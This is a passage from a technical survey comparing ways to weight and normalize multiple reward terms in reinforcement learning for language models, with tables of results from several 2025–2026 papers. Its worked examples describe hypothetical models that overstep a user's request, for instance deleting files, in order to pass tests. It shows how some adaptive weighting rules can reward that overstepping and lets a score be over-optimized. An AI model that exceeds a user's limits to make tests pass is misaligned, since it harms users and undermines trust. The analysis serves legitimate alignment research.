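| | 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 38.3% |
| | 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 70.4% | 17.1% | 43.8% |
| | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 70.6% | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| GDPO | 1 | 68.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| | 0.75 | 68.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 70.4% | 12.1% | 31.9% |
| | 0.5 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 70.8% | 12.3% | 32.1% |
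| | 0.25 | 69.3% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 71.2% | 13.8% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the length weight left violations on AIME below 3% under both rules, and they were slightly more common at a weight of 0.75 than at 0.5. They clearly increased only at 0.25, but stayed below 5%. Average accuracy changed by a point or less. AIME accuracy rose steadily under joint normalization, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but that difference is about one problem out of 30.

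With the conditional reward, every cut in the weight raised violations on AIME. Under joint normalization, violations rose by fairly similar amounts with each cut, and accuracy rose too. Under GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues call the conditional version more predictable, which is true of the direction of the change but not of its size under GDPO.

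Making the reward conditional had a much larger effect than any change of weight. Under joint normalization, making it conditional at a weight of 1 raised AIME violations from 2.1% to 29.2%, while cutting the unconditional reward's weight to a quarter raised them only to 4.9%.

The likely reason is that the plain reward gives credit for short wrong answers. With a length weight of $w$, a short wrong answer gets $w$ and a long one gets zero, so on a problem the model cannot solve, it can increase its reward only by writing a shorter answer. Joint normalization also cancels the weight when only one term varies, so in a group where every answer is wrong, a length weight of 0.25 pushes toward short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. With the conditional reward, every wrong answer gets zero, so these groups produce no update. A long correct answer also always scores higher than a short wrong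 one, whereas the two tie under the plain reward with equal weights.

### Why a lower weight can change so little

A term that is easy to satisfy may reach its maximum at any reasonable weight. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller DeepSeek model with equal weights, the length score was nearly perfect after about 100 of 500 steps under both rules, while correctness first dropped and then recovered. A lower weight may make such a term take longer to reach its maximum, but it changes the end result only where the terms still conflict, as on problems that need more than 4,000 tokens.

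Under per-term normalization, a change in a term's standard deviation can also offset a change in its weight. In a group of 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of the length score falls from 0.5 when half are too long to 0.24 when only one is. Since each term is divided by its standard deviation, a length weight of 0.5 late in training has about the same coefficient as a weight of 1 had at the start.

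Training software can cancel a change of scale too. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its software capped the size of the gradient, which determines the update, at 1. Before capping, every nonzero gradient was 2 to 38 times that size, so making all advantages larger or smaller would have changed little. A bonus could matter only by changing the advantages relative to each other.

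### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two training runs with the same reward weights can also end differently because of their seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as which responses the model samples. *QLPO* (2026) reports GRPO runs from three seeds on the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 points for average accuracy over five benchmarks and 1,076 tokens for average response length, which had a mean of 9,256 tokens.

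If accuracy varied as much in Liu and colleagues' setup, four runs with identical weights would typically span about one point, as much as their whole plain-reward sweep did under joint normalization. The 2.3-point rise in the conditional sweep is less likely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues do not report repeated runs for either sweep.

Other experiments were similarly noisy. *Competence-Based Evaluation* tested a bonus for agreement between answers at weights of 0 and 0.5, with two seeds per weight. Changing the seed moved its main measure by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the effect of the bonus was within that range.

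Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best-replicated sweep in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and added a score for each segment of a solution. To estimate how much a segment helped, they let the model continue from several points and checked how often it reached the right answer. They standardized this score before weighting it, so the weight did not depend on the score's units.

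Varying the weight among 0.25, 0.5 and 1 had no clear effect on accuracy, which stayed within 3 points of training on final answers alone over 14 paired seeds. With a weight of 5, accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with final answers alone over eight seeds. That loss is more than twice the 5.6 points that training on final answers had gained.

Singh and colleagues compared the updates from the heavily weighted score with an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. The two stayed almost perfectly aligned even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Meanwhile, the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs, measured by KL divergence. Singh and colleagues suggest that training had over-optimized the score. A judge of user intent could plausibly cause the same failure at a high enough weight, even if its ratings were sound at the start.

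*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies models trained to agree with their own most common answer, which can cause training to collapse. It adds a term that encourages exploration and predicts, before the experiments, how much weight the term needs to prevent collapse. The experiments varied this weight for two versions of the term, with three seeds each. With both versions, training collapsed at the nearest tested weight below the predicted threshold but not at the nearest one above it. Raising the weight further lowered accuracy, so the useful range was narrow.

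In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers, varying the weight of a length-based penalty on wrong ones. Their results show how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect of the weight.

| Weight on wrong answers | Collapse first marked at step | Final accuracy on MATH-500 | Final tokens per response |
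|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | – | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The five runs in Lee and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence for their conclusion that any nonzero weight leads to collapse. The run with the smallest nonzero weight collapsed first, and one of the two runs without the penalty ended with the lowest accuracy. If four of the five runs had collapsed by chance, the survivor would still have been one of the two zero-weight runs 40% of the time. Their explanation is also uncertain, because it assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward, while shorter ones lose more under the formula they give for the runs.

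The second zero-weight run shows that rewarding brevity only when an answer is correct does not guarantee stable training, even though a conditional reward did well in Liu and colleagues' sweep. However, the two rewards differ in that Lee and colleagues' bonus keeps growing as a correct answer gets shorter, while Liu and colleagues' is the same for any correct answer under 4,000 tokens.

Some length sweeps behave smoothly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the reward according to length. As the penalty weakened, responses grew steadily longer, while performance improved and then leveled off. *ExpThink* (2026) gives long correct answers a reduced reward. When that reward was zero, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong responses. A reward of 0.7 raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses over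 50% longer. As in GDPO's conditional sweep, length here changes the reward for a good answer instead of adding a separate reward.

### Compromises that a weighted sum skips

The results of a sweep can also jump because some of the available compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose training on the bug-fixing task could produce three models. One nearly always finishes the task but often oversteps the request, one is cautious, and one is in between. The next table gives their pass rates, average judge scores and total rewards at three judge weights, with the test weight fixed at 1.

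| Model | Tests passed | Judge score | Total, judge weight 0.8 | Total, judge weight 1 | Total, judge weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| In between | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.38 |

The first model is best when the judge weight is below 1, and the cautious model is best when it is above 1. Moving the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 would change the best model's pass rate from 90% to 30%. The in-between model is never the best, because it would need a weight above 1.4 to beat the first model and below 0.71 to beat the cautious one.

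On a plot of the two scores, the in-between model lies below the straight line joining the other two models. The Pareto front, the set of best compromises, then bends inward, and a weighted sum cannot select points on that part of it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give this as one of their main reasons for changing weights during training.

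The argument is weaker for language models because they sample their responses at random. A flexible enough model could behave like the first model half the time and like the cautious one the other half, which would average 0.60 on both scores. That would beat the in-between model and fill in the inward bend. The jump at a weight of 1 would remain, though, and a model that oversteps on half its attempts may not be the compromise the developer wanted. None of the weight sweeps above shows that its front bent inward.

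Other ways of combining scores can select the in-between model. Ranking models by their worse score would do so here, since 0.55 is higher than 0.30. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smooth version of a related rule worked better than weighted sums on inward-bending fronts, but still had trouble when the front also had gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear combinations failed in practice with PPO. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums more generally, because they let a gain on one value make up for a loss on another. It recommends ordered objectives or constraints for hard priorities.

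### Adjusting weights by hypervolume or gradient

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on the model's latest progress. After each step, they test the model and compute its hypervolume contribution $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$. With two scores, this is the area the new result adds to the region already covered by the best earlier results. The factor is

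$$m=0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}),$$

which is 0.5 when the model has found no new compromise and approaches 2 for a large advance.

This rule multiplies every term by the same factor, so it does not change the trade-off rate between them. Under GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor shared by all rollouts. The GRPO results with and without the factor differed by up to 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens of length, differences that are due only to chance if the software used the standard formula. REINFORCE and RLOO, the other two algorithms tested, do not divide by the standard deviation, so the factor mainly changes the size of their updates.

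The second method does change the weights and does not use a stated priority. It starts from equal weights and updates each one in proportion to

$$w_i\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta I_i}{\mu}\right),\qquad I_i=\Bigl\langle g_i,\sum_k g_k\Bigr\rangle,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for term $i$, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that score. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ set the speed of the change. A term gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

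Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three reward terms, each either 0 or 1. The terms rewarded correct answers, responses shorter than the running average, and clarity, which they measured by looking for explicit steps such as "first" and "second". The table shows their GRPO results, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run. The first column lists the weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity, in that order.

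| Weights | Learning rate | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Constant | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| Equal | Constant | 83.2% | 687 | 93.5% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | Constant | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Decaying | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Equal | Decaying | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | Decaying | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Gradient rule | Decaying | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

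The six runs with fixed weights form another sweep. Doubling the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points under the constant learning rate schedule and raised it by only 0.1 points under the decaying one. The schedule had a larger effect on length than the weights, although the two sets of runs also differed in other optimizer settings. The gradient rule clearly beat fixed weights under the decaying schedule, but one fixed setting under the constant schedule did about as well. During training, the rule lowered the weight on brevity from a third to about 0.2, yet responses were shorter than with any fixed weights under the same schedule, which again suggests that the weights were not the main influence on length.

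With REINFORCE, the gradient rule reached 80.2% accuracy, while fixed weights reached at most 76.4%. But the REINFORCE runs varied so much that Lu and colleagues repeated each setting three times with a constant learning rate and reported only the run that converged fastest. This makes it hard to rule out chance as the cause of differences in the hypervolume rule's REINFORCE results.

The gradient rule needs a separate gradient for every term. It reached its best compromises in 6.1 fewer steps on average, out of about 70, but when He and colleagues reimplemented it with two terms, each step took 159% to 189% longer. The rule also depends on the units of the scores, since multiplying a score by ten makes its gradient ten times as large.

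The rule also takes weight away from a term that opposes the others, which is a more serious concern for user intent. Suppose the test term has a gradient of length 2, the user-intent term has one of length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.6. Then $I$ is 2.8 for the tests and −0.2 for user intent, so the rule moves weight toward the tests when the two conflict. Lu and colleagues found that their methods helped little when terms truly conflicted, as length and accuracy did for two 8-billion-parameter models from Mistral and Meta.

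### SAW and the ratio of spread to mean

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), the method that He and colleagues propose, only needs each score's mean and standard deviation over the batch. It weights each term by its share of the coefficients of variation:

$$\omega_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l\mathrm{CV}_l},\qquad \mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}{\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}.$$

The weights are meant to reduce the noise from reward terms the model has nearly mastered. They can multiply either the raw scores before joint normalization or the standardized scores in GDPO. A study by He and colleagues tested both versions, along with Lu and colleagues' gradient rule, on tool calling. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

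| Model | Normalization | Equal weights | Gradient rule | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Joint | 32.6 | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| | GDPO | 33.8 | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Joint | 36.3 | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| | GDPO | 35.6 | 36.4 | 36.6 |

SAW scored highest in all four rows, but its lead over the gradient rule was 0.2 points or less in three of them. It beat equal weights by 0.1 to 1.0 points. On a summarization task scored out of 20, it raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 under joint normalization and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. The same language model judged the summaries in training and evaluation, so the gain may partly reflect how that model scores summaries. SAW's clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per step.

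SAW's main weakness is that adding a constant to a score changes that score's weight. If a judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 4 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same ratings have a mean of 2, so the ratio is 0.5. Per-term normalization would treat the two scales identically, but SAW reintroduces a difference between them.

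He and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The ratio needs a positive mean, so they shift any score that can be zero or negative by its lowest possible value, and they say this preserves the order of the terms. That may be true in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed. For example, a second term with a ratio of 0.8 would get less weight than the judge on the first scale and more on the second.

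For a 0-or-1 score with an average of $p$, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 9.9 when 1% of rollouts succeed, 1 when half do, and 0.1 when 99% do. SAW therefore gives a score much more weight when successes are rare than when failures are equally rare, although the standard deviation is the same in both cases. If half the rollouts pass the tests and 99% stay within the user's request, the test score gets 91% of the weight and the score for staying within the request gets 9%.

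SAW measures spread over the whole batch, so it also counts differences between prompts. If the model always passes the tests on half the prompts and always fails them on the other half, the test term gets a high weight even though every rollout in a group gets the same test reward.

### SA-MRPO and the room left to improve

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes SA-MRPO (Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization), which reduces a term's weight as its average approaches the maximum. It starts from GDPO's standardized scores and replaces each weight with

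$$\tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma,\qquad s_k=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(r_k)-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the possible range that the average score has reached, so $1-s_k$ is the room left to improve. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly saturation reduces the weight, and $\gamma=0$ gives GDPO. Unlike SAW's ratio, $s_k$ does not change when a developer adds a constant to the score and to both its limits.

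The most useful comparison uses the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained with rewards for correctness and for length. The length score falls from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. In the table below, the first two results columns cover four mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over two runs for SA-MRPO and three for the other trained models. The last two columns cover a separate evaluation with three runs per trained method.

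| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Tokens | Correct answers | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 | 32.7% | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 | 44.8% | 0.997 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 | 45.2% | 0.996 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 | 51.0% | 0.927 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 | 53.3% | 0.923 |

The benchmark gap between SA-MRPO and SAW is too small for two and three runs to settle. The separate evaluation gives stronger evidence, with a lead of 2.3 points at nearly the same length score and standard deviations below one point. (A GRPO run with joint normalization did much worse, but it had extra reward terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting.)

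Much of the gain over GDPO probably comes from allowing longer responses. A lower fixed length weight could in principle have the same effect, but the paper does not report such a run. GDPO's sweep suggests that a moderate cut to the weight might not be enough, whereas SA-MRPO keeps lowering the weight as the length term saturates. In this setup, $\gamma$ gave fairly steady control over the tradeoff between correctness and length. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 increased correct answers from 47.6% to 54.0% and lowered the length score from 0.986 to 0.899.

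The benefit was less consistent in other experiments. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 26.4% at $\gamma=0$ to 28.0% at 0.5, then fell slightly. SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four coding benchmarks, but it also produced programs with errors more often on three of the four.

The discount can do more than shrink an advantage. Suppose a rollout does well on one term and badly on another. Let $\chi$ be how many times larger the more saturated term's contribution is before discounting, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the room left on the more and less saturated terms. The paper proves that the rollout's advantage changes sign at

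$$\gamma^\star=\frac{\ln\chi}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}.$$

In a hypothetical batch, half the rollouts pass the tests and 99% stay within the user's request. In one group of eight, four rollouts pass, and one of those four oversteps the request. That rollout's standardized scores are +1 for the tests and −2.65 for the request. With equal weights, GDPO gives it a combined score of −1.65 before the batch step, so the optimizer makes it less likely. SA-MRPO multiplies the two scores by $0.5^\gamma$ and $0.01^\gamma$, so their sum becomes positive when $\gamma$ exceeds $\ln 2.65/\ln 50$, or about 0.25. At $\gamma=0.75$, the sum is +0.51, and the optimizer makes overstepping to pass the tests more likely.

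With the same group and $\gamma=0.75$, the rollout's score is negative when more than about 14% of rollouts in the batch violate the constraint, and positive when fewer do. Since the term would regain weight if violations then became more common, the violation rate may settle above zero. In mathematics runs on five benchmarks in three configurations, overlong responses were more common under SA-MRPO than under GDPO in 10 of 15 cases, though never above 1.7%.

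A reward may also appear to have room to improve when it has none. If a judge never scores above 0.8, a perfect model still appears to have 20% to go, so the judge keeps more weight than it should. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tested a related problem by randomly setting 30% of length scores to zero. Correctness fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points under SA-MRPO, 2.3 under SAW, 5.9 under GDPO and 10.2 under DVAO, with one run per setting.

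### What a stated priority means when weights adapt

He and colleagues point out that a developer can still set priorities under SAW by multiplying each adaptive weight by a fixed one, $\alpha_k$. Multiplying a score by a constant does not change its ratio of spread to mean, so SAW does not cancel the priority. SA-MRPO's formula includes a fixed weight $w_k$ for the same purpose.

A fixed weight has a different meaning when combined with SAW or SA-MRPO. Under joint normalization with fixed weights, a weight of 2 on staying within the request and 1 on passing the tests means that one violation always counts as much as two failed tests. With SAW or SA-MRPO, the weight of 2 doubles whatever the rule would otherwise have given that term, and that amount changes during training.

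The table shows how many failed tests one violation offsets when the stated weights are equal. The figures are for large groups in which half the rollouts pass, with the same rates for all prompts. Under these assumptions, the standard deviation cancels in GDPO with SAW, and each raw score is effectively divided by its mean.

| Rule | 50% of rollouts overstep | 10% overstep | 1% overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
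| Joint, fixed weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 1 | 1.67 | 5.03 |
| Joint with SAW | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| GDPO with SAW | 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Under GDPO, each violation counts for more as violations become rarer, while under both adaptive rules it counts for less. Doubling the stated priority in either adaptive rule doubles how much a violation counts, but it still counts for less as violations become rarer. For one violation to count at least as much as one failed test when 1% of rollouts contain a violation, a developer would need a priority of 10 under joint normalization with SAW and 3.7 under SA-MRPO.

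That decline is reasonable for a term such as brevity, because a model that is already concise can be allowed to think longer about hard problems. It is harder to justify for a limit the user has set, such as not deleting files. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges that its rule does not require the model to keep what it has already learned. A developer could exempt a term for such a limit from the adaptive rule, but the published comparisons of SAW and SA-MRPO adapt every term.

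## Experiments that make one term conditional on another

A weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another, at a rate that may shift during training. Some methods instead rank the terms by priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines this strictly, so that a gain on a lower-priority objective can't compensate for a loss on a higher-priority one. The conditional length reward in GDPO's weight sweep is a simple example that puts correctness before brevity. In other designs, the first term is a check of the user's constraints or a limit on how often violations may occur. The choice of first term largely determines whether user intent or task completion takes priority when the two conflict.

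### Verifier first, reward model second

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a math verifier with a reward model in a method called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). HERO splits the rollouts for a prompt into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward-model scores $s_i$ separately in each part:

$$R_i=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha m_i & \text{if rejected}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta m_i & \text{if accepted}\end{cases}\qquad m_i=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s}.$$

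The minimum and maximum cover only rollouts with the same verifier outcome. Rejected answers therefore score between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one. The table shows four rollouts with made-up scores and $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, the setting for easily verified problems.

| Verifier | Reward-model score | Plain sum | HERO reward | Advantage |
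|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 5 | 6 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Accepts | 3 | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Rejects | 9 | 9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Rejects | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The plain sum ranks a wrong answer first because the reward model gives it a high score. In HERO, the reward model shifts the advantages by only 0.2 within each part.

The small range limits the reward model's influence only in groups where the verifier accepts some rollouts and rejects others. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four rollouts, only the reward-model scores vary, so they produce full-size advantages. Tao and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since the verifier alone would give no signal in these groups.

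HERO also multiplies every reward for a prompt by a weight that grows with $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its reward-model scores:

$$w(\sigma)=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a running average and $k$ sets the steepness. The aim is to emphasize prompts on which rollouts differ. But standard GRPO cancels this weight, as it did Lu and colleagues' hypervolume factor. Tao and colleagues report that the weight added 1.2 points on easily verified benchmarks and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. If their software kept the usual division, those gains are due to chance.

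Qwen3-4B-Base was first given a short round of supervised training, then trained on 2,000 problems. The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily verified answers and two whose answers are harder to verify.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
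| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Verifier | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Verifier | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

Plain blends with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier reached 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4% accuracy on HardVerify-Math, compared with 73.2% for HERO. This is the best direct evidence that ordering two scores can work where reweighting them does not. However, the scale of the reward model's scores may have put the blends at a disadvantage. The average score rose above 30 in one of the team's other runs, and if the blends used raw scores, even a weight of 0.9 on a 0-or-1 verifier would have had little influence.

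Much of HERO's gain came from ranking the answers that the verifier rejected. Varying the rewards among only the rejected answers raised HardVerify-Math accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%, while varying them among only the accepted answers raised it to 65.2%. A likely reason is that many rejected answers were right. On 750 responses to hard-to-verify problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones.

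### The user's constraints first

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) reverses the order for creative writing. One model scores the quality of a text, and another checks whether it meets every constraint in the request, such as a word limit. RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the score of every response that breaks a constraint. It sets $\delta$ separately for each group so that even the best-written of these responses scores below the group's average.

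Suppose $k$ of $n$ responses break a constraint, the highest quality score among them is $v$, and all $n$ scores add up to $S$. After the deduction the group mean is $(S-k\delta)/n$. For the best violation to fall at least $\gamma$ below it,

$$v-\delta\le\frac{S-k\delta}{n}-\gamma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{nv+n\gamma-S}{n-k}.$$

Liao and colleagues generally set $\gamma$ to 0.5. In their example, a user wants an advertising slogan for extreme sports equipment that starts with the letter X and has no more than 15 words. The quality model gives 8.9 to a 13-word response that starts with "Xtreme" and 9.0 to a 16-word response that starts with "eXperience", so training on quality alone would favor the second. If the group contains only these two responses, the formula deducts 1.1 from the second, which lowers its score to 7.9. The advantages are then +1 for the slogan that follows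 the request and −1 for the other.

Under this rule, a violation can still rank above a compliant response. In another of their examples, two compliant responses score 8 and 3 and a violation scores 8. With $\gamma=1$ the deduction is 4, which lowers the violation's score to 4. This is below the mean of 5 but above the compliant response that scored 3, so training discourages that compliant response more strongly (−0.93 against −0.46 for the violation).

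The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench measures writing quality, while ComplexBench and IFEval measure instruction following.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
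| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

RLMR beat the equal-weight average on all three benchmarks, but it also filters out uninformative groups and replaces them with new ones. Comparing the last three rows suggests that the adjusted penalty produced most of the gain in instruction following, while the filter produced most of the gain in writing quality. Liao and colleagues tested only one fixed weighting, so a heavier weight on the constraints might have closed part of the gap.

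### A second score only when the first is silent

HERO uses the reward model in every group, whereas VeriGate uses its step-level scores only in groups where every rollout fails. VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, then standardizes these sums over all steps in the group. A step that leads to sound reasoning thus gets more credit than one that scores well itself but leads to poor reasoning.

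Agrawal and colleagues tested VeriGate with and without its gate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 24.8% over six benchmarks and VeriGate averaged 27.8%. Using the step scores on every prompt, in place of the verifier, lowered the average to 21.7%. The gate made a bigger difference for a cruder reward that multiplies all step scores together, raising its average from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's gain over GRPO is less certain, because more than two-thirds of it came from one benchmark, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 42.0% and VeriGate 43.6%.

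*H²R* (2026) scores how well a math solution follows a set of hints and tests how strictly that score should depend on a correct answer. Accuracy was 45.7% when only correct answers could earn the hint score, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. These figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the strict gate's lead may be only two or three problems.

### How a gate can weaken

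Normalization can undo a gate written into the reward. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models with GDPO on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. A response passed if its main score was at least 0.5. If it failed, its score on a secondary term, such as length, was capped at its main score.

Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct and one loses 0.01 on the length score. Per-term normalization gives that answer a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong one gets only −1.87. A trivial difference in length on one prompt therefore counts for more than a wrong answer on another. Joint normalization has the same problem, with advantages of −2.65 and −1. (Leng and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes their figures slightly smaller.)

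When the main score is graded, the secondary term can also reverse the ranking of two passing responses. For example, a shorter program that passes 60% of its tests may outrank a longer one that passes 90%. Dropping the secondary terms raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3 points.

CONCUR instead adjusts the standardized secondary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions. A response with a higher main score can't get a lower secondary score, and responses with a perfect main score must all get the same secondary score. Leng and colleagues report higher average scores with CONCUR than with seven other methods or without the secondary terms. But the second condition can remove differences that matter for user intent. If tests provide the main score and a judge provides the secondary one, the one-line fix and the fix with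 60 extra lines both pass, so they get the same adjusted judge score. An adaptive version lifts this condition for a secondary term that tends to agree with the main score, but not when the main score is pass or fail.

Some gating formulas do not enforce the priority they are meant to. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to write research proposals, describes its reward as lexicographic, meaning that primary criteria come first. There are five primary and four secondary criteria. A proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets, while any other proposal earns one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore earns 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns 5.

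Multiplication is a softer alternative for graded scores. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies the task reward $R$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ the group average. A response with no task reward gains nothing from being short. With a subtracted length penalty, by contrast, task reward fell at every penalty weight in the paper's comparison. Multiplying still allows trade-offs between responses that earn some task reward, as CROCODIL's preference for untouched code over a bloated fix showed.

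### A weight that responds to a limit

Developers can also state a limit on average behavior and let training find the weight that enforces it. This is the Lagrangian method, and the weight is called a multiplier. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, apply it to conflicts between a system prompt, in which the operator of a service sets rules, and a user's request. They maximize the average score for serving the user, $J_{\text{user}}$, while requiring the average score for following the system prompt, $J_{\text{sys}}$, to be at least $\tau$. Training looks for the model that maximizes

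$$J_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,(J_{\text{sys}}-\tau),$$

and after each step it updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(\operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{sys}})-\tau)\bigr).$$

If compliance averages 0.6 and the limit is 0.7, $\lambda$ grows by $0.1\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Once compliance exceeds 0.7, $\lambda$ shrinks and the user's request regains influence. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes. In a safety experiment in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose and fell as expected, and loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless.

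On prompts where the two instructions conflict, Qwen3-4B started with scores of 0.64 for the system prompt and 0.32 for the user. Training only on the system prompt gave 0.76 and 0.24, and training only on the user's request gave 0.51 and 0.77. HIPO reached 0.70 and 0.64. Across five models, it scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on the system prompt in conflicts, very close to the limit. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed weighted sum, so their results show that the multiplier can bring a score to a chosen limit, but not that it gives a better compromise than a well-chosen weight.

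### Standardizing before the multiplier

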